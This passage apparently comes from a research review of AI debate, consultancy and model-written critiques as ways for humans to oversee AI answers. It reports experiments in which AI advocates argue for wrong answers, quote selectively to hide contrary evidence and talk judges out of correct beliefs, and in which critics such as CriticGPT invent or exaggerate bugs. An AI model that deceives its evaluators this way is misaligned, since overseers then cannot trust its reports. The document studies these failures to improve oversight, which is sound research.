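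Debates lasted three rounds. The two debaters wrote at the same time, so each could reply to the other only from the second round. The researchers limited every transcript to 900 words and gave consultants twice as many words per turn as debaters. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and the quality of their explanations, not on accuracy. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

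The judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. The ten-point gap between debate and consultancy matches the one Michael and colleagues found and is based on more verdicts. It was statistically significant both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the advocates (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions did not raise judges' accuracy in debate.

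Khan and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in consultancy to the consultants who defended wrong answers. They weighted right and wrong consultants equally, so an average accuracy of 78% means the wrong ones convinced the judge between 22% and 44% of the time. In debate, the wrong side won 12% of the time. An opponent therefore prevented between 45% and 73% of the deceptions, which is consistent with the 60% from the debates between people.

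The causes of error were similar too. In consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from the consultant in 74% of the wrong verdicts, and had gone along with a consultant who had no plausible evidence in 14%. In debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes in 67% of the wrong verdicts, and had failed to answer the opponent adequately in 26%.

#### How far judges could trust their own confidence

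These judges could state at most 95% confidence. They were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy. In debate they tended to be underconfident, unlike the judges in the earlier study, who were overconfident at the top of the scale.

Underconfidence is useful if a judge can decline to decide. In the debates where judges could not ask questions, Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict below 75% confidence. This left 65% of the verdicts, of which 94% were right. The overall accuracy of 88% implies about 77% accuracy on the discarded verdicts. Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy whichever threshold the researchers chose. Someone using a critic could likewise act on the confident verdicts and check the others more fully, provided that misleading critiques do not also make judges confident.

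Several judges had answered each question, so the researchers could also pool their verdicts. Weighting each verdict by the judge's confidence raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also helped in consultancy, which suggests that the same misleading case did not fool everyone. This partly supports the human juries discussed earlier. However, the team could not tell how much of the gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes and how much from averaging over weak performances by the honest debater.

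#### More persuasive advocates

If training rewards advocates for winning, they will become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues used model judges to test how this affects the judge's accuracy. They built 20 debaters of varying strength by using different models and selecting from more or fewer drafts, then ranked them in a tournament with a chess-style rating system. The more persuasive debaters gained a larger advantage from being assigned the right answer. When two copies of the same debater argued, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive.

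Selecting consultants for persuasiveness had the opposite effect and lowered the judge's accuracy. Wrong consultants gained more from the selection than right ones did, possibly because developers had already trained these models to give good answers. The models therefore argued well for the truth from the start and had more room to improve at defending falsehoods. A critic whose critiques go unanswered is in a similar position, which suggests that choosing its most convincing critiques could also make a judge less accurate.

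The comparison overstates debate's advantage, however, because the model judge was unusually gullible. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) pointed out that it believed consultants about 90% of the time. Its accuracy in consultancy was 54%, which would result from believing 94% of right consultants and 86% of wrong ones. Human judges were much better at resisting wrong consultants, and their accuracy was 78%. Michael reported that a follow-up with a calibrated judge, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), still found a significant gain from stronger advocates only in debate. But the follow-up also found that when advocates spoke only once, more skilful consultants made the judge more accurate.

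Only a partial check exists for human judges. Khan and colleagues found that people were less accurate when judging debates by two less persuasive models than debates by GPT-4-Turbo. The weaker models were also less convincing as consultants, so judges' accuracy differed less between consultants arguing for the right answer and those arguing for a wrong one. Both findings match the results with model judges, though the people answered different questions in this test.

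### What verified quotes do

Khan and colleagues used a program that compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified or unverified. They state that their results hold only where advocates can show verified evidence. Without it, an advocate for a wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct, and a judge who had never seen the real story could not tell. Of the 16 judges who returned a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotes.

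The researchers used a model judge to test how much quotes mattered. Accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy when advocates could argue but not quote. It was higher when they could only quote than when they could do both, so the prose around the quotes helped the wrong side more than the right one. This agrees with the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, in which human judges did at least as well with excerpts alone as with excerpts and arguments.

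Verifying quotes does not stop an advocate from choosing them selectively. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer often quoted genuine passages that seemed to support it and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. The judge had no good way to tell an honest consultant who had no contrary evidence from a dishonest one who was hiding it. A critique of a long document can mislead in the same way, by quoting a real sentence and leaving out the one that changes its meaning.

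Debate helps the judge by giving someone a reason to quote a sentence the other side left out, not by showing the judge more of the text. In the debates between people, judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in consultancies, and were still more accurate. Consultants quoted slightly more per round than debaters did, and their sessions lasted longer, but the same person chose all the quotes.

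### Did the replies make the difference?

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why debate helped their judges but not those of Parrish and colleagues. Their debaters had to expect further criticism as long as the judge remained unconvinced, which discouraged claims that an opponent could refute. The judges could also ask questions. Finally, they could not skim the story, so they had to rely on what the debaters told them.

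The later results suggest that the first two explanations are incomplete. Khan and colleagues fixed the length of their debates in advance, and their judges still reached 88% accuracy and did just as well without asking questions. The judges' inability to skim the story is a more convincing explanation. In the two-turn study, judges answered about 75% of questions correctly using only the story and the excerpts, so the arguments had less room to help them than to help judges without the story, who started from 50 or 60%.

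The findings also look more contradictory than they are because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared showing judges two opposing arguments with showing them only excerpts chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, a weaker baseline, so their judges might have gained from debate simply by seeing both sides' quotes, even if neither side had answered the other.

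Of the four studies, only the two-turn study measured human judges' accuracy before and after a reply was added, and it found almost no effect. Under the 60% scheme, correct verdicts fell by 0.6 points after the counterarguments and stayed level among judges who saw only the new excerpts. Under the 75% scheme, correct verdicts rose by 4.1 points with the counterarguments and by 3.4 points with the excerpts alone. These judges could consult the story, so replies may matter more to judges who cannot.

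Tests with model judges gave similar results. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, and accuracy in debate was highest after one or two, even though nobody can reply in the first round. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, model judges were as accurate after one turn as after two.

That study also suggests that training models against an opponent can help the judge even when no one replies. It compared one-turn debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two separate consultancies, one for each answer. In a single turn the two formats look identical to the judge, and before training they gave equal accuracy. After training, the judge reached more accurate verdicts with arguments from models trained to win debates than with arguments from models trained as consultants. A critic trained against an opponent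 might also make fewer false charges, even if no one answers a particular critique.

Some evidence still suggests that replies matter to human judges. A quarter of the failed debates between people ended after one round, before either debater could respond to the other, and inadequate responses by the honest side contributed to about a quarter of the failures with GPT-4-Turbo. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same things happened in successful debates. Neither study gave human judges opposing arguments without replies about a story they couldn't read, which would have separated the effect of a reply from the effect of hearing both sides.

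### How much depends on hiding the text

Hiding the story from the judge gives the advocates something useful to tell it, and the benefit of debate has been hard to reproduce when nothing is hidden. Khan and colleagues first tried debate on ten standard sets of questions with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, and GPT-4 did better on nine of them by answering alone. Claude 2, a weaker model, also gained nothing from judging debates between copies of GPT-4 on questions where neither model had private information. Those models are old, but Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked the text and had mixed results otherwise.

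Lacking a document also differs from lacking expertise. The human judges in these experiments could understand any passage of the story once someone quoted it. A patient may read the decisive sentence quoted from a medical study without recognising that it is decisive, and would then depend on an opponent to explain why it matters, which these experiments hardly test.

Judges also start with few opinions about the answers when the source text is fiction. In 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Even so, in 29% of the failed debates between people, the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. People who check claims about health or politics often start with much firmer views. Carro and colleagues tested human judges on such claims without a hidden text.

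## Experiments on real-world claims about which judges have beliefs

A judge who already has an opinion may need little evidence to accept a wrong critique that supports it, but a great deal to accept a correct critique that contradicts it. Two teams have tested such judges without hiding any text from them. Both asked each judge for an answer before and after the advocates spoke.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The team screened 650 people online and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream scientific views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. These general views do not settle the specific claims, since someone can believe firmly in masks and still not know whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The advocates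 were copies of GPT-4o with scientific sources to cite, and the judge could question them over three rounds. After removing poor-quality sessions, the team had 448 consultancies and 448 debates.

Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker beliefs, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments that they expected few people to know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. For each one, they wrote a true and a false general statement (for instance, that people have or have not built working supersonic aircraft) and ten pairs of more specific statements. Anyone who accepts the false general statement is more likely to accept the false specific ones. Claude Opus 4.5 played every advocate, with up to 100 words per turn and three turns per debater. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy.

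One debate concerned American policy on supersonic flight. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government paid for research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976. The second replied that no supersonic airliner had ever worked reliably, and that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. Judges who remember Concorde will recognize that this reply is wrong, but on a topic they know nothing about, such as exascale computers, they can only compare two confident accounts.

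### Accuracy before and after

| Study and format | Verdicts | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy in both studies and consultancy did not. Rahman and colleagues found a ten-point difference in final accuracy between the formats (p < 0.01), but only 68 people produced the 896 verdicts, so the evidence is weaker than 896 independent verdicts would be. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of climate claims and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. Since the COVID-19 figure is ten, the advantage on climate claims was presumably about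 four.

The evidence for a difference between formats is weaker in the study by Carro and colleagues. Accuracy rose significantly in debate (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests) and did not change significantly in consultancy, but this does not show that the formats differ. After the session, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges were right. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

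The groups also started ten points apart. The debate judges began at 41%, below chance, so they would probably have improved somewhat by guessing again. Their final 57.6% is not, on its own, reliably better than chance.

Two of the study's other experiments give firmer evidence, because their participants also read a debate alone and gave a verdict before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 in the other. Neither rise is statistically significant by itself. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 moved from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, an imbalance that would very rarely arise by chance. Debate therefore helped these judges, probably by about ten percentage points rather than the sixteen in the headline result.

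### When a wrong adviser contradicts a judge who is right

A judge who has the right answer and then hears a consultant argue against it is in much the same position as someone whose sound answer gets a misleading critique. Rahman and colleagues had 140 such sessions. They assigned the consultant's side at random, so they could compare these sessions with ones in which the consultant supported the judge's right answer.

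| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Right at the end: all | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 135 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 83 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |

Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a wrong consultant contradicted them. Some might have changed their answer anyway, since 10% of those whose consultant agreed with them also ended up wrong. The difference between the two groups, about 40 percentage points, is a better estimate of the harm the wrong consultant did.

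Judges changed their answer in 60% of the 223 sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, although the team's summary is that agreement tends to reinforce beliefs and disagreement often triggers resistance. Judges changed their answer more often when the consultant was right (75%) than when the consultant was wrong (51%). Their accuracy in these sessions still fell, from 62.8% to 58.7%. Because most judges had been right to begin with, the consultant was wrong in 140 of the sessions, and judges gave up more correct answers than incorrect ones.

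The style of the arguments would have given judges little warning that a consultant was wrong. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the methods of persuasion in the transcripts. Consultants on both sides most often cited conflicting evidence, which the models detected for 43 to 48% of claims when the consultant was wrong and 52 to 56% when the consultant was right. Emotional appeals and attempts to build rapport were rare. Wrong consultants appealed to critical thinking slightly more often than right ones.

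Across all sessions with a wrong consultant, the judge ended up siding with the consultant 63% of the time, compared with 40% in the consultancies between people that Michael and colleagues ran. The figure is higher partly because 39% of the judges facing a wrong consultant already believed the wrong answer.

### What an opponent changes

The published percentages from both studies allow a count of how many judges moved in each direction.

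| Study and format | Started right, ended wrong | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 31% (85 of 275) | 46% (79 of 173) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 15% (43 of 283) | 45% (74 of 165) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 44% (18 of 41) | 41% (16 of 39) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 11% (4 of 38) | 35% (19 of 54) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate, three groups together | 16% (25 of 157) | 35% (58 of 167) |

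Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of the judges who started out wrong, but debate misled far fewer of those who started out right. This pattern holds in both studies, despite their different topics, advocates and participants. Comparing only judges who began with the same kind of answer also avoids the problem of unequal starting points. In the study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy misled 18 of the 41 judges who started out right, while debate misled 4 of 38. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference in final accuracy could be.

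An opponent also makes a right consultant less likely to correct a judge. The similar correction rates obscure this because the consultancy rate combines sessions with right and wrong consultants. In the COVID-19 study, a right consultant with no opponent corrected 75% of the judges who were wrong, while debate corrected only 45%. A wrong consultant with no opponent misled 51% of the judges who were right, while debate misled only 15%. In the earlier formula for replies, the opponent defeated about 70% of the wrong cases (*w*) and 40% of the true ones (*t*). These figures are rough, like the estimates from the hidden-text debates, but they suggest that an opponent defeats a larger share of true cases on contested claims than on questions about a hidden story, where *t* was about 5%.

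Judges reached the right answer in 84% of sessions with a single adviser who was right, 37% of sessions with one who was wrong, and 70% of debates. At those rates, a judge would do better with a single adviser than with a debate if the adviser is right more than about 70% of the time, as many AI models now are on factual questions. The main reason to add an opponent is then to guard against error on questions where the adviser may be deceptive or where a confident mistake would be especially harmful.

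### The effect of prior belief

In the COVID-19 study, sceptical judges were not easier to mislead. With debate, both groups were about equally accurate (71% for mainstream judges and 69% for sceptical ones). Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63% to 56% and raised that of sceptical judges from 59% to 64%. The two groups responded similarly when the consultant was right (see the table of consultants), but when a wrong consultant contradicted a judge's correct answer, 61% of mainstream judges gave way, compared with 39% of sceptical judges.

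The difference is uncertain, though if it is real, a general distrust of confident advice might explain it. When Rahman and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for the same people judging several claims, neither the gap between the groups in consultancy (p = 0.11) nor debate's apparent tendency to close it (p = 0.13) was significant. The groups were also almost equally accurate before the debates, at 64% and 62%. Sceptical views about the pandemic evidently did little to predict whether a person would get these particular claims right, so the study is a weaker test of mistaken beliefs than its recruitment suggests.

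Carro and colleagues designed their statements so that the general belief would matter more, and it did. Before the debate, judges who held the true general belief were right about the specific statement 62% of the time, and those who held the false one 20% of the time. After the debate, the figures were 70% and 44%. Judges with the false belief gained more, which narrowed the gap from 42 points to 26, but they were still wrong more often than right. With fewer than 50 judges in each group, neither gain is statistically significant on its own. Among the consultancy judges, the gap was about 23 points before the session and 24 after.

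The team also tested whether a debate corrects the underlying belief or only the answer to one question. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered the question the advocates had debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the plausible range for the 58.4% is 49% to 67%, so the correction may carry over fully, or the judges may have done no better than guessing.

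Judges' confidence in their first answer may matter more than which side they are on. In the COVID-19 study, judges whose initial confidence was 40 or lower out of 100 abandoned a right answer 41% of the time in consultancy and 12% of the time in debate. For those above 70, the figures were 27% and 13%. The least certain judges were the easiest to mislead when nobody answered the consultant, and having an opponent protected them the most. Carro and colleagues also found that debate helped less confident judges more, but the difference was only about four points and could easily be chance.

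### What a supervisor can do with the judge's confidence

Consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 in consultancy, while accuracy fell. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, although accuracy improved. Among the COVID-19 judges, mainstream judges who began with a wrong answer and kept it became 20 points more confident in consultancy and 10 points in debate.

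Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is much worse. They were overconfident in both formats, mostly when they stated probabilities above 80%.

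Confidence can still help a supervisor decide which verdicts to check again. Carro and colleagues took a pool of verdicts that people had given after reading debates and discarded those below a chosen level of confidence. Accuracy was 61.3% for the whole pool, 74.0% for verdicts with a confidence of 75 or more, and 75.0% for those at 85 or more. Only 27.6% of the verdicts met the higher threshold. These figures imply that about 56% of the verdicts below 85 were right.

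A supervisor could therefore send the uncertain verdicts to an expert first. But if the supervisor accepted the confident verdicts unchecked, one in four would be wrong. Confidence was a much better filter in the hidden-text debates of Khan and colleagues, where keeping roughly two-thirds of the verdicts raised accuracy to 94%. The present result also covers only judges who heard both sides. After a consultancy, in which confidence rose without any gain in accuracy, filtering by confidence might not work at all.

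The confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" and did not ask for a probability, so a judge who chose 75 was not necessarily claiming a 75% chance of being right. To use such ratings in practice, a supervisor would have to use questions with known answers to measure how often judges are right at each confidence level.

### Juries

Carro and colleagues provide the main human evidence on juries in debate. They formed 72 groups, each made up of three people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Both increases are statistically significant (p = 0.028).

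These were the largest gains and the highest final accuracies among the human experiments, but most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. The team compared votes before and after the debate, and individual members had also gained 13 points. Measuring the effect of voting requires comparing a group with a single judge who has read the same debate. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, which is close to what the groups achieved, so voting in threes seems to have added about four points. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

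A jury is also likely to be wrong when most of its members share a mistake. In groups where most members held the false general belief, the majority was right 19% of the time before the debate and 42% afterwards. Where most held the true belief, accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. The theory of juries predicts this weakness, which would be most serious when a misleading critique appeals to a common misconception.

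Talking to other judges did not improve accuracy. In one experiment, people met in online rooms of two to four with a neutral coordinator and discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Few changed their minds, and those who did moved in both directions about equally. Yet their average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 71 after the discussion. In another experiment, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within chance. If a supervisor has three judges, these results favour collecting their verdicts separately.

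### Model judges

Replacing the human judges with AI models mostly removed the benefit. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models they considered weaker than the debaters. Without instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debate and 78.9% after it, though the drop was just short of statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Three other commercial models did not change significantly, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

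The commercial models' training data probably included many of the facts, so debate could add little. The team therefore also instructed models to hold the true or the false general belief. With these instructions, two of the five commercial models improved significantly. In Claude Sonnet 4, debate strengthened whichever belief the team had assigned, and accuracy among judges with the false belief fell from 13% to 8%. The team had told the model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons, so these results may partly reflect how a model resolves conflicting instructions rather than how easily an argument misleads it.

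Panels of models conformed to the majority. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a member who disagreed with the other two gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of different models, each given a different personal background, lone dissenters gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%. Increasing the panel from three members to seven made no reliable difference in any format.

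Rahman and colleagues had more success with GPT-4o as the judge. It was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people, and 78.5% of the time when the team gave it a human participant's beliefs and background and told the debaters about them. The two studies used different models, claims and instructions, so their disagreement has no simple explanation, but it does show that an improvement in human judges doesn't guarantee one in model judges.

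### Why judges did worse than in the hidden-text experiments

After debates about a story hidden from them, human judges reached 84% accuracy in the study by Michael and colleagues and 88% in the study by Khan and colleagues. On real-world claims, they reached 70% and about 59%, the latter in the study by Carro and colleagues. Weak advocates are unlikely to explain the 59%, because Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model than GPT-4-Turbo, which argued both sides in the debates run by Khan and colleagues.

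Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. This explanation fits the models that already knew the answers, but it fits the human judges less well. They knew little about the topics and started near 50%, so they had as much to learn as someone who has not read the story.

A better explanation for the human results is that the judges could not tell which of the new information was true. In the hidden-text experiments, verified quotations kept debaters from inventing passages unnoticed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about technology without sources, and participants were told not to look anything up. Under those conditions, a false claim that Concorde never worked looks much like a true claim that it did. GPT-4o had sources in the COVID-19 study, but both sides could cite research, and a judge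 without medical training may not know which paper settles the question.

The debate judges in the study by Carro and colleagues also had less practice and less to read than those in the study by Khan and colleagues. Each saw one debate of at most 600 words and could not question the debaters. Khan and colleagues used transcripts of up to 900 words and a selected group of judges who each gave dozens of verdicts.

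Some of the errors may come from the statements themselves. Carro and colleagues wrote them from sources such as NASA material, and no specialist in the subjects checked them. One true statement is that the pandemic prevented astronomers from capturing a new image of a particular black hole in 2020. Its false counterpart is that researchers suspended such work that year because of the pandemic and a perceived lack of progress. Both statements give the pandemic as a reason, so an honest debater must show that the perceived lack of progress is invented, which is hard to do in 100 words without a document to quote.

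## Experiments that give evaluators written critiques

People who receive a written critique can usually check it against the source, such as the article being summarized or the program being reviewed. The judges in the debates about technology had no such document, so wrong critiques should be easier to reject than wrong arguments were in those debates. Because the two main studies used critics trained to be helpful, they show how much harm an ordinary critic's mistakes do, not what a deceptive critic could achieve.

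### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues showed evaluators a story or article of up to about 3,000 words, with a short summary of one aspect of it. The evaluators had to list every flaw they could think of in the summary, reading only as much of the source as they needed. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by a "helpfulness" score shown beside each one.

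Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers checked the evaluators' lists of criticisms. The study reports the number of valid criticisms and their share of the total, which together give the number of invalid ones.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
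| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The critiques helped evaluators considerably, and each criticism an evaluator made was about as likely to be valid as it was without them. But evaluators made more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose by roughly 70%. A writer revising the summary can ignore invalid criticisms, but a judge who rejects any criticized summary will reject more sound ones. If invalid criticisms were made of sound summaries at the same rates and independently of one another, the share of sound summaries with at least one invalid criticism would rise from about 21% to 32%.

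Nobody measured that share, because every summary in this check had a planted flaw. The true figure could be higher, since the team made the model critique even perfect summaries. Evaluators of those summaries would have seen a full list of critiques, none of them valid.

Evaluators working alone reported flaws in 54% of ordinary model-written summaries. With critiques, they reported flaws in 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of seven. False alarms may account for some of this change, but how much is unknown.

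Evaluators were selective, adopting roughly one critique per summary out of as many as eight, although they edited only 15% of those they adopted. Seeing more critiques also led them to list more flaws. In an earlier trial, they listed 0.74 flaws per summary on their own, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

The helpfulness scores may have guided evaluators' choices. The model had learned to score critiques from people's verdicts on earlier ones, so a high score meant that a person would probably accept the critique, not necessarily that it was true. In one published example, a summary contained the phrase "foremost principals". The critique that the word should be "principles" scored 0.70, and a garbled one that proposed adding an "a" scored 0.15. In another example, about measures against the coronavirus, the model's critique was that a Navy hospital ship was irrelevant. A person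 rejected this critique, but it scored 0.51, higher than a critique the person accepted, which scored 0.39. Everyone who saw critiques also saw the scores, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much evaluators relied on them.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's critique scores could separate honest summaries from misleading ones without a human judge. Comparing the scores of the model's best critiques worked less well than using its direct estimates of whether each summary had a flaw.

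The critic had learned by imitating critiques that people wrote, and the team thought it was unlikely to write one that a person wouldn't. That limits how misleading its critiques could be. A critic rewarded for convincing evaluators would not have this limit. The case for using critics also depends on critiques being easier to judge than answers, and the study found little evidence that they are. People agreed about which of two critiques was better around 75% of the time, no more often than they did when comparing two summaries.

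### Bugs caught and bugs invented

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, by RLHF. Contractors ranked several critiques of the same program, usually with a description of its planted bug, and a rating model learned from these rankings to score CriticGPT's critiques. The descriptions helped contractors rank critiques that found the real bug above ones that merely sounded expert. But planting bugs also meant that most programs used in training contained one, which gave the critic little practice at recognising correct code.

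CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and raised more nitpicks than they did.

One published critique identifies a real bug but also includes exaggerated complaints. The program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's location began with that text. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. It also wrote that opening files in read-only mode might create "unintended vulnerabilities", which McAleese and colleagues cite as an example of overstating a problem. A reviewer who has just confirmed the first complaint may well trust the second too much.

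The team found that longer critiques caught more bugs and invented more. To control this, they had the critic generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

*r* + *λn*,

where *r* is the rating model's score, *n* is the number of passages in the program to which the critique objects, and *λ* sets how strongly the choice favours longer critiques. Raising *λ* produces more complete critiques that also contain more false or trivial complaints. The team could choose any point along this trade-off but did not know which would give the best training data. To find out, they would have had to repeat the whole training process for each setting.

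Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their finished reviews had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than reviews by people working alone. Reviewers therefore removed some of the critic's mistakes, but it also led them to endorse false or trivial problems they would not have raised on their own.

Raters still preferred reviews written with CriticGPT to unaided human reviews about 60% of the time on programs with naturally occurring bugs. But every program in the test had a known bug, so an invented bug could make a review worse without making its verdict wrong.

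### Choosing between two answers

Model-written critiques did not clearly help in two smaller experiments where evaluators had to choose an answer instead of listing flaws. In one of these, the abandoned comparison test by Saunders and colleagues, human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, so good enough critiques could help evaluators with this kind of task.

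The other experiment had an objective answer key. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems. In each pair, one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one, without running the code. The critiques did not help them significantly.

The team attributes the result to a mismatch in effort. They had to generate many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs. The critic was also an early version. Still, the task shows a difficulty that is hard to see when critics only list flaws. Both solutions received a critique, even though the correct one had no real failure to criticize. The contractor had to work out which objection was serious, and a fluent critique of each solution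 gives little help with that.

### Answers first rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly unrelated to code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

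The team describes these as hundreds of errors that the critic found. But the evidence that they were errors is that a reviewer agreed with the critique after reading it. The reviewer would also have agreed if the critique had misled them into rejecting a correct answer.

The gap between 24% and 6% also does not measure how much the critiques changed reviewers' minds, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. A good critic reports problems mainly in answers that have them, so reviewers might have marked down more than 6% of those answers without seeing a critique.

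Suppose CriticGPT flagged problems in 100 answers and reviewers marked down 24 of them. If all 24 were seriously flawed, the critiques exposed errors the first reviewers had missed. If only 10 of the 100 were seriously flawed, at least 14 of the 24 were marked down wrongly. The published figures are consistent with either case. To tell which is true, researchers would need experts to establish which answers were flawed, and other reviewers to rate the same answers without the critiques.

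False alarms do more harm in training if they follow a pattern, because a critic that repeatedly objects to the same harmless feature would teach the model to avoid it. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones.

The researchers found a partial remedy in giving priority to answers whose critiques the rating model scored highly. These critiques were more likely to catch a problem and less likely to invent one. A team with limited review time could therefore start with the highest-scoring critiques, but would still have to check them.

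### Invented bugs in everyday code review

AI critics still invent bugs, several generations after CriticGPT. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which proposes a way to filter AI-written bug reports, describes the effect on curl, a widely used data-transfer program. The project permanently stopped paying for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. At that rate, maintainers had to read more than 19 unconfirmed reports for each confirmed one. They may have found this workload unmanageable even if they correctly rejected nearly all the bad reports.

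The same paper describes more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreeing that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security flaw that did not exist. Even the agents reviewing the claim specifically to refute it failed to do so, but a single practical test disproved it. A reply from another AI gives little protection if both AIs make the same mistake. When a critic claims that a program will fail, running the program may be a better way to check the claim than arguing about it.

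Developers ignore much of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 AI review comments, cites earlier research in which about 60 to 70% of such comments remained unresolved. These figures do not show how many comments were wrong, because a developer may skip a correct suggestion that is not worth the trouble or adopt a poor one. Adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than human suggestions did.

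Reviewers were much more accepting in a controlled experiment. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code alone, starting from a ChatGPT review, or starting from a review that the researchers wrote to cover all the major issues and ChatGPT rephrased. On average, developers kept 89% of the issues the AI raised.

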